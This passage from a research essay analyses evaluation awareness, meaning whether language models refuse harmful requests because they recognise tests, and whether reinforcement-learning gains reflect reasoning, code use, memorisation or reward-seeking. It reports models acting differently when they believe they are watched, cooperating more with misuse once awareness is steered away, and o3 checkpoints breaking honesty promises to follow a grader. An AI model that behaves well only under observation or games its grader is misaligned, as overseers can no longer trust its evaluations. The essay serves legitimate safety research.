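The last term cancels the part of the change that lies along r, so the block pushes towards refusal as strongly as it would have without the intervention. The rest of the change remains.

With 10,000 neurons, the refusal rate on SorryBench was 59.7% normally, 54.0% under the full intervention and 57.3% under the modified one, which kept the refusal component. Keeping that component therefore restored 3.3 of the 5.7 points, or 57%. The table splits the other 2.4 points by whether the model had mentioned a test in its normal response to the same request, and gives each share with its 95% interval in brackets.

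| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusal (points) | Responses with stated awareness | Refusal direction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 10% (−9 to 31) | 51% (0 to 97) | 39% (−7 to 87) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 4% (−6 to 12) | 57% (35 to 83) | 39% (16 to 62) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 | 5% (−2 to 11) | 48% (31 to 64) | 47% (32 to 63) |

The estimates for 5,000 neurons are too imprecise to be useful. For the larger sets, Feng and colleagues conclude that stated awareness explains little of the fall, that about half comes from the refusal direction, and that the rest is an upper bound on how much unstated awareness contributes.

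### Which shares are upper bounds?

The 4–10% share for stated awareness is an upper bound on the effect of the statements themselves, because in responses containing such statements, the intervention also weakened any unstated awareness the model had.

For the same reason, the remainder of 39–47% is not an upper bound on the effect of unstated awareness. It covers only responses that did not mention a test, but a model that mentions a test has presumably also recognised it, and that recognition could affect refusal independently of the statement. Including those responses raises the figure to 43–52%. Even this figure is an upper bound only if none of the other changes made refusal more likely, since such changes would offset part of the effect of awareness.

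The remainder may also include effects unrelated to awareness. Among responses without stated awareness, fixing 10,000 random neurons lowered refusal by 1.4 points, while the remainder for 10,000 selected neurons is only about 2.2 points. The result for 20,000 neurons is more convincing, because fixing that many random neurons did not lower refusal and the remainder is about 4.4 points.

The refusal-direction share is the hardest to interpret. Awareness of being tested might activate a neuron whose output pushes the model towards refusing. Awareness would then cause the refusal, but the decomposition would count the effect under the refusal direction. Alternatively, the neuron might respond to anything suspicious about a request and separately promote both refusal and remarks about tests. The shares would be the same in both cases, so unstated awareness could carry nearly all of the effect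 or hardly any of it.

### The choice of direction and the order of removal

The estimates also depend on which refusal direction the researchers use. When Feng and colleagues used a single direction from one layer throughout the model, the share for 10,000 neurons fell from 57% to 35%, while the share for 20,000 rose from 48% to 55%.

One direction per layer may not capture all of refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), even five-dimensional subspaces failed to capture refusal fully in two smaller models. Any part of refusal that the direction does not capture is counted in the remainder. The direction may also capture more than refusal, because the requests a model refuses are probably more harmful than the ones it answers, and may look more like tests. Preserving the direction could then preserve some awareness too.

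The comparison first removes everything except the refusal component, and then removes that component. Researchers could instead start by removing only the refusal component. As with the two ways of splitting a total effect, the order matters if the influences interact, and they may well interact here because each response is either a refusal or not. If either influence alone is enough to make the model refuse, removing one changes nothing, and then removing the other produces the whole change.

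Feng and colleagues did not test the reverse order. If removing only the refusal component had lowered refusal from 59.7% to 58.5%, its share would have been 21% instead of 57%.

### Measures of awareness that disagree

A better measure of awareness would help, but existing measures often give conflicting results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared a probe's scores with what six models wrote in response to 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. The probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones reasonably well, with an AUC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. But its scores hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested, with correlations below 0.19 in every layer. Steering along the probe's direction nevertheless made some models mention tests more often.

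The weak correlations are less surprising given that at least 94% of responses showed no stated awareness. If 6% of responses show some, even a probe that ranks all of them above the rest can reach a rank correlation of only about 0.4.

Asking a model directly whether it was being tested can give a different result from counting how often it says so spontaneously. The UK AI Security Institute found that when asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. The institute also found less spontaneous awareness in a preview of Opus 4.5 than in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both could distinguish tests from deployment when prompted. A fall in spontaneous mentions is therefore poor evidence that a model recognises fewer tests. However, asking may prompt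 the model to consider whether it was being tested when it had not done so before.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. The descriptions also indicated this awareness in 4% of ordinary coding sessions.

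Steering towards awareness raised this measure, but that is weak support for the measure, as it would be for a probe that reads a steered direction. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic gave stronger support, because it lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried. They caution that the measure can compare conditions but does not show how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

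*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) tests such methods in a case where the correct result is known. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations using ten probes and two other families of methods, but none was reliable.

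The symbol is an imperfect proxy. The model used it on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench, unless the prompt was labeled as an evaluation. In real conversations with users, it used the symbol 14.8% of the time, more often than on those HarmBench requests. The symbol may mostly indicate that a prompt looks like an exam question, which would make it less useful for studying refusal.

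Awareness can also affect behaviour when a model does not mention it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied two models trained to use type hints more often in evaluations. They resampled the models' reasoning until they detected no mention of being tested. One model still used 7% more type hints in evaluations, and the other used 65% more.

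### Capability tests and safety tests

Evaluation awareness may not be a single mediator. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts that often led it to mention being tested. The refusal rate was 35% among responses that did not mention a test, 43% among those that described the user as testing the model's capabilities, and 80% among those that described the user as testing its safety.

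Among responses that mentioned a test, steering towards awareness raised the proportion that mentioned only capabilities from 29% to 57% and lowered the proportion that mentioned only safety from 44% to 19%. An intervention that increases awareness overall could therefore reduce awareness of safety tests, the kind associated with refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri point out that steering also changes which responses mention a test at all, so these figures do not show that it changed the model's view of any particular request.

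The researchers also inserted sentences about one of the two kinds of test into model reasoning that had not mentioned a test. The effects of the two kinds of sentence differed by 21.9 points in the main comparison, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. Its discussion associates sentences about capability tests with less refusal, while its results section says they mostly reduced compliance. The experiment is evidence that the kind of test matters, but it doesn't establish which kind makes the model refuse more.

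Feng and colleagues counted both kinds as awareness. Their small estimate for stated awareness could therefore be an average of larger effects in opposite directions.

### Steering in safety audits

AI companies have to make decisions despite this uncertainty. In the system card released with Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic did not report full results from tests involving blackmail and other extreme scenarios. Anthropic explained that the model often said it was being tested, so the company did not trust the model's behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025).

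Another approach is to suppress awareness and repeat the test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes Anthropic doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. This is consistent with awareness having reduced misbehaviour, but a feature for suspicious content might also help the model recognise harmful requests.

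Later results for Claude Mythos Preview make a direct effect on refusal more plausible. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the system card, steering against awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. If the model had been behaving well mainly because it recognised tests, one might expect all of these behaviours to increase. But the pattern could also arise because the model had little tendency to deceive or seek power in the first place.

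Researchers could change evaluation awareness without steering by rewriting harmful requests to be more realistic. They could randomly give a model the original or rewritten version of each request and compare refusal rates. The rewrite would have to leave the apparent harm unchanged, because a model would refuse less often if a request seemed less harmful, whether or not it recognised a test. Independent raters could check this before the experiment, which is easier than checking everything that a steering vector changes inside a network.

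## Do training gains in language models run through the capacity claimed for them?

When training raises a language model's score on mathematics problems, its developers often say that the model has become better at reasoning. To assess that claim, we need to know which parts of the network carry the gain, what capacity those parts represent, and whether training created the capacity or only made the model use it more. Researchers can now locate a gain quite precisely, but they cannot tell from its location which capacity it reflects or where that capacity came from.

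### Locating a gain by patching between models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, separately for each of three tests, using 1,024 examples per test, to produce three specialist models. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and PubMedQA contains yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research.

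Asiaee then ran the original model and a specialist on the same text, and inserted some of the specialist's activations into the original. Earlier patching studies changed the text and kept the model the same, whereas here the text stays the same and the treatment is fine-tuning. For a set S of components, the recovery is:

(average score of the original with S patched − average score of the original) / (average score of the specialist − average score of the original)

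The numerator is Pearl's version of the indirect effect. The score is the average log-probability of the reference answer and the end-of-text marker that follows it. Asiaee ranked 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks by their individual effects, then patched the highest-ranked ones together.

| | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain recovered by 5 of the 408 components | 34% | 93% | 103% |
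| Gain recovered by 16 components | 69% | 98% | 102% |
| Share of the gain from the end marker | 6% | 89% | 62% |
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 2.0% | 22.7% | 40.4% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 3.5% | 23.9% | 54.1% |

Recovery can exceed 100% because a patched model sometimes scores slightly better than the specialist.

Asiaee attributes the gains on MMLU and PubMedQA to formatting, stopping and the mix of answers in the training data, so reproducing them with five components does not show that those components hold knowledge of MMLU or of medicine. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so neither model showed knowledge of its subjects, and most of the gain came from learning to stop after the answer. The PubMedQA specialist answered yes to 99.7% of the test questions, probably because about 93% of its training examples had that answer. Always answering yes would have been right 54.0% of the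 time. The mathematics gain, the only one that five components could not reproduce, owed little to the end marker.

Even where the gain is located in the model can depend on the order of patching. On GSM8K, patching all the attention heads recovered 74% of the gain, patching all the MLP blocks worsened the score by 161% of the gain, and patching both recovered 100%. The heads therefore contribute 74% if we patch them first and 261% if we patch them last, so the share of the gain that runs through them has no single value.

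### Gains from random rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a grader rewards or penalises the attempt, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. If the grader rewards correct answers and scores rise, the natural explanation is that the model has learned which ways of reasoning work. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Its accuracy before this training was 49.4%.

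| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about which answers are right, so the model did not need that information to gain 21.4 points. In a control run where the probability of a reward was zero, accuracy did not change. Among the other model families trained, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models almost never benefited from the incorrect and random rewards, and sometimes got worse.

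Learning from correct answers may still have contributed to the 21.4 of the 29.1 points from correct rewards, because two kinds of training can reach similar scores through different mechanisms. Some of the evidence suggests that these two did.

### Writing code as a rival mediator

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have added (0.956 − 0.65) × 32.9 = 10 points, about half of the accuracy gain. This calculation again uses the product of coefficients, and it may be confounded as usual, because the model may write code for problems that are easier for it.

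Shao and colleagues therefore manipulated the use of code in three ways:

- They made the model begin each answer with a sentence saying that it would use Python. Accuracy rose by 15.0 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.
- They rewarded any answer containing the word "python". After 20 training steps, over 99% of answers contained code, and accuracy rose by at least as much as it did with the added sentence.
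- They blocked code by refusing a reward to any answer containing that word. The format reward then stopped helping. The reward for incorrect answers still worked as well on MATH-500 but less well on harder tests, and the reward for correct answers still produced gains.

The first two manipulations show that code can raise this model's score, and the third shows which gains depend on it. Code seems to account for most of the gain from the format reward but not for all of the other gains. Under correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as its answers in ordinary language improved, which also suggests that it learned something besides using code. However, the block changes the reward as well as the mediator, because it rewards the model for writing in ordinary language. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which wrote code often and badly, got worse under the format reward alone but gained 8.9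 points when the block was added.

Random rewards can favour code because GRPO, the training algorithm, clips its updates. GRPO compares each reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem, so without clipping, random rewards would make a given attempt more likely as often as less likely. Clipping limits how far each token's probability can move, typically to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot rise by 20%, since that would take it to 1.02, so the limit can only restrict its falls. Likely tokens therefore drift upwards, and the model does more of whatever it already tended to do. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, training with random rewards no longer reliably produced the improvement, and results rose or fell by chance from run to run.

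*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) challenges this account. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect rewards, the study found the effect of clipping too small to matter and found gains in models outside the Qwen family. The study attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes for random rewards to reinforce. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

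### Memorised test questions

A simpler explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%, which rules out a general ability to guess how problems end.

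The 53.6% is higher than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues recorded with complete problems, so their prompt probably lowered the model's score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format lowered the untrained model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent benefit of training came from reversing this drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what a few worked examples in the prompt can achieve without training.

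To remove memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on 700 of each. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, and the trained model eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained one. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement. They conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by bringing back memorised answers.

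But the two tests differ in more than memorisation. Long decimal calculations may give a model less opportunity to benefit from a change of style than MATH-500 does. Wu and colleagues also had to give partial credit for near misses in the correct-reward condition, because exact answers were rare. *Exploration vs Exploitation* objects that researchers have found contamination in Qwen only on evaluation sets such as MATH-500, and that the problems used for training in the paper came from elsewhere. This is a poor defence of any gain measured on MATH-500, because memorising the test is enough to inflate the score.

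Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the network. After training with incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the full texts became less predictable. In Llama, both became less predictable. The researchers then patched activations from the trained Qwen model into the original. This restored much of the gain at layers before 21, but recovery dropped sharply at layer 21. From this and other evidence, they conclude that the model retrieves stored answers in layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower performance on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

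These experiments are better evidence about where in the model the gains arise than about whether they come from memorisation. Yan and colleagues treated every problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so a problem it newly solved by reasoning would also have counted as memorised. Recovery was also high in the layers before 18, so the choice of layers depends largely on where the high recovery ended. On LiveMathBench, where they expected no memorisation, accuracy rose slightly, and the same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that training improved the format of the answers or drew out existing abilities.

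Later work makes it unlikely that memorisation is the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated word problems and OLMo-2-7B, whose developers have released copies from many points in its training. From one of these checkpoints, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting level of 13.5%. But four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, reaching between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

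### Did training create the capacity or draw it out?

Two models with the same score can differ greatly in how much they improve with training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the problems. After training with the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. They use the term "reachability" for the performance a model can attain from its current state with a given kind and amount of training.

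They measure it with random rewards because correct ones could teach the task. If each reward is an independent coin toss, training would be the same with any answer key, so an average gain cannot come from information in the rewards about which answers are right. The table shows how the response changed over OLMo-2's original training.

| Checkpoint | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
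|---|---|---|
| Early (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of main training (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| After 5 billion more tokens of selected data | not shown here | 26.8 |

At the end of main training, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% to about 82%, while random rewards did little. Even a difference this large does not show whether reinforcement learning taught the model to solve these problems or brought out an ability that was already there but needed correct rewards to emerge.

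One of their experiments is a mediation analysis in all but name. A model learns from its own answers, so a later checkpoint may gain more because it writes better answers or because it learns more from the same answers. Mao and colleagues saved the answers from two checkpoints, attached random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on each set. The average gains over 16 runs, in points, were:

| Checkpoint trained | Earlier checkpoint's answers | Later checkpoint's answers |
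|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Later | 4.5 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint's advantage is 13.7 − 0.6 = 13.1 points. Of those, 9.2 run through the answers if we hold the later checkpoint fixed and change the answers, but only 2.3 do if we hold the earlier checkpoint fixed. The missing average E[Y(1, M(0))] is the 4.5 in the table, but the split still depends on which checkpoint we hold fixed, because a better learner gains more from better answers.

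The 4.5 also depends heavily on one run, which had the highest final accuracy in that group, 80.0%. Its gain of 66.5 points contributes 4.2 points to an average over 16 runs, and the other 15 runs hardly improved. More runs would be needed to estimate the split with any confidence.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Training on these problems with random rewards raised accuracy on real ones from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Neither the inputs nor the rewards contained any arithmetic, so this is good evidence that training drew out something the model could already do. However, the 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, and choosing the best run requires knowing the correct answers. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may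 only have learned to produce its existing answers more consistently.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different measure for models that learn from labelled examples. It estimates how much information the model has to absorb from the labels. The measure is the sum, over all training examples, of the model's loss on each example just before learning from it minus the final model's average loss on new examples.

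Suppose two models each need 2 bits to encode a label before training and 0.5 bits after training on 1,000 examples. We can total the bits each model uses above 0.5 per label during training. If the first model's loss falls to 0.5 after 20 examples, its total is 20 × 1.5 = 30 bits. If the second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000, its total is about 750 bits. Both models start and finish with the same scores, but it is much more plausible that the first already had the capability. A low total does not prove this, because learning the format of the answers also produces a rapid early improvement. The total is also near zero when the labels are random, so it has to be considered alongside the size of the gain.

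### Blocking a trait during training

Besides refusing to reward code, researchers can block a mediator during training by steering the model's activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues build a steering vector for a trait such as sycophancy, then add it while fine-tuning the model on data that would normally make it more sycophantic. Because the vector already supplies sycophancy, the model can fit the data with less change to its weights. Once the researchers remove the vector, the model is less sycophantic than if they had fine-tuned it without the vector.

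This could show whether some other effect of training depends on the trait. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model more sycophantic and also raises its user ratings. If ratings rise just as much with the block, the gain does not depend on sycophancy, provided the block worked. If ratings no longer rise, sycophancy may have mediated the gain, but the vector may also have disturbed something else, such as warmth. As with any eliminated effect, the gain might also have required some sycophancy without being caused by the increase in it.

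A block that has no effect is also hard to interpret, especially early in training. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered successive checkpoints of one model towards anger. Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could express anger before that. A researcher who tried to block a trait at an early checkpoint might therefore find no effect even if the trait mattered.

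### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever earns a reward behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes the grader rewards. They fine-tune it on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe these rewards. Telling the model this in a prompt would work less well, because it might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

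Changing only the models' beliefs about the grader was uninformative. In early experiments, researchers trained models to please a particular authority, such as the company's leadership, and then taught them through documents that some authority preferred a certain style of code. The models adopted the style to about the same extent whichever authority the documents named, because they inferred that the authority they were trained to please would want it too.

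Højmark and colleagues therefore instil two opposed beliefs at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and that users prefer the alternative. Another copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference:

rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when users prefer it

For most comparisons, they converted the rates to log-odds so that changes near 0 or 1 would still be visible. They checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each version consistently sided with the authority it had been trained to please.

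They then applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

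According to the documents in both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint mostly followed the grader. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader also rose during training, although the trend varied between tests.

This is an encouragement design, and it isolates how strongly beliefs about the grader affect behaviour. It does not show how much of reinforcement learning's effect on everyday behaviour runs through reward-seeking, because that also depends on what the model believes when nobody has instilled beliefs in it.

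Later checkpoints might also respond more to the documents because they absorb them better. If so, they should have become more sensitive to conflicts between other authorities too, such as users and the leadership. In those comparisons the difference stayed flat or changed comparatively little, which is good evidence against this explanation. One side effect of the documents was that both versions made the model break fewer promises than before at the early checkpoint, which Højmark and colleagues suspect happened because it had read so much about honesty. Subtracting one condition from the other removes a side effect only if it is equally strong in both.

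Steering gives some further support. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This would happen if the model had been earning reward partly by using that representation, but also if the steering had damaged its general performance.

### Do gains on different tests fit one capacity?

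If training works only through a single capacity, the gains on different tests should be proportional to the tests' loadings on that capacity, as VanderWeele and Vansteelandt showed. None of the studies of random rewards estimated loadings or tested this condition. Some of the figures from Shao and colleagues allow a rough check without loadings. If random and correct rewards both act through one capacity, and scores rise linearly with it, the ratio of the gain from random rewards to the gain from correct rewards should be the same on every test.

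The ratio is 21.4 / 29.1 = 0.74 on MATH-500 and 10.2 / 15.3 = 0.67 on the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students. On the 2025 AIME, held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This suggests a lower ratio on new problems, as one would expect if memorised answers explained some of the gain from random rewards. But each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and gains in accuracy may not be linear in the underlying capacity.

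In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues now conclude that large gains on Qwen models can arise without a genuine improvement in capability. Whether correct rewards improve a general capacity for reasoning is a separate question that would need its own study.

### A study that could test the claim

Suppose researchers want to test the claim that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems improves multi-step reasoning, and that they name the use of code as the rival mediator. They could train copies of the same model under four conditions:

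1. Reward correct answers.
2. Reward correct answers only if they contain no code.
3. Reward any answer that contains code, whether or not it is correct.
4. Reward correct answers only if they avoid some harmless and equally common feature, such as numbered steps.

The fourth condition measures how much a restriction on style alone lowers performance. The researchers should also test the untrained model with a few worked examples in the prompt, since a gain that prompting can match is not evidence that training created a new capacity.

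Everyone's favourite benchmark would be a poor outcome here. The researchers should write new problems of several kinds after the model's training data ends, for example word problems, logic puzzles and planning tasks. They would estimate the loadings beforehand from the scores of many other models, and use partial credit so that success thresholds do not distort the gains. Suppose the loadings are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and training produces these gains in points:

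| Condition | Word problems | Logic puzzles | Planning | Answers with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20 | 12 | 5 | 95% |
| Correct answers, code blocked | 10 | 8 | 5 | 1% |
| Code only | 10 | 4 | 0 | 99% |
| Correct answers, numbered steps blocked | 20 | 12 | 5 | 95% |

Dividing the gains in the first row by the loadings gives 20, 15 and 10. These are unequal, so training did more than raise one capacity. With code blocked, the results are 10, 10 and 10, as an improvement in a single capacity would produce. The gains from code alone exactly equal the gains lost when code is blocked, and blocking numbered steps does not reduce the gains. The researchers could then say that about half of the gain on word problems comes from writing more code, and that the rest is consistent with better reasoning.

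If rewarding code alone had added only 2 points on word problems, blocking code would still remove 10 points, but most of that loss would come from code and better reasoning working together. The share credited to each would then depend on which was removed first.

Each condition needs many runs because a single run affected Mao and colleagues' averages so much. If final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, 16 runs per condition would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 points. That is enough for the word problems in this example, but not for much else. With a standard deviation of 20 points, which is closer to what random rewards can produce, the same precision would take about 400 runs per condition.

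Blocking the word "python" would not be enough, because a model could write code in another language or describe a program in words. Raters who do not know which condition an answer comes from should check for both. They should also record the length of each answer, because a model that works for longer might improve on all three kinds of problem in proportion to their loadings. To rule that out, the researchers could repeat the code-blocked condition with a limit on length and see whether the 10, 8 and 5 points remain.
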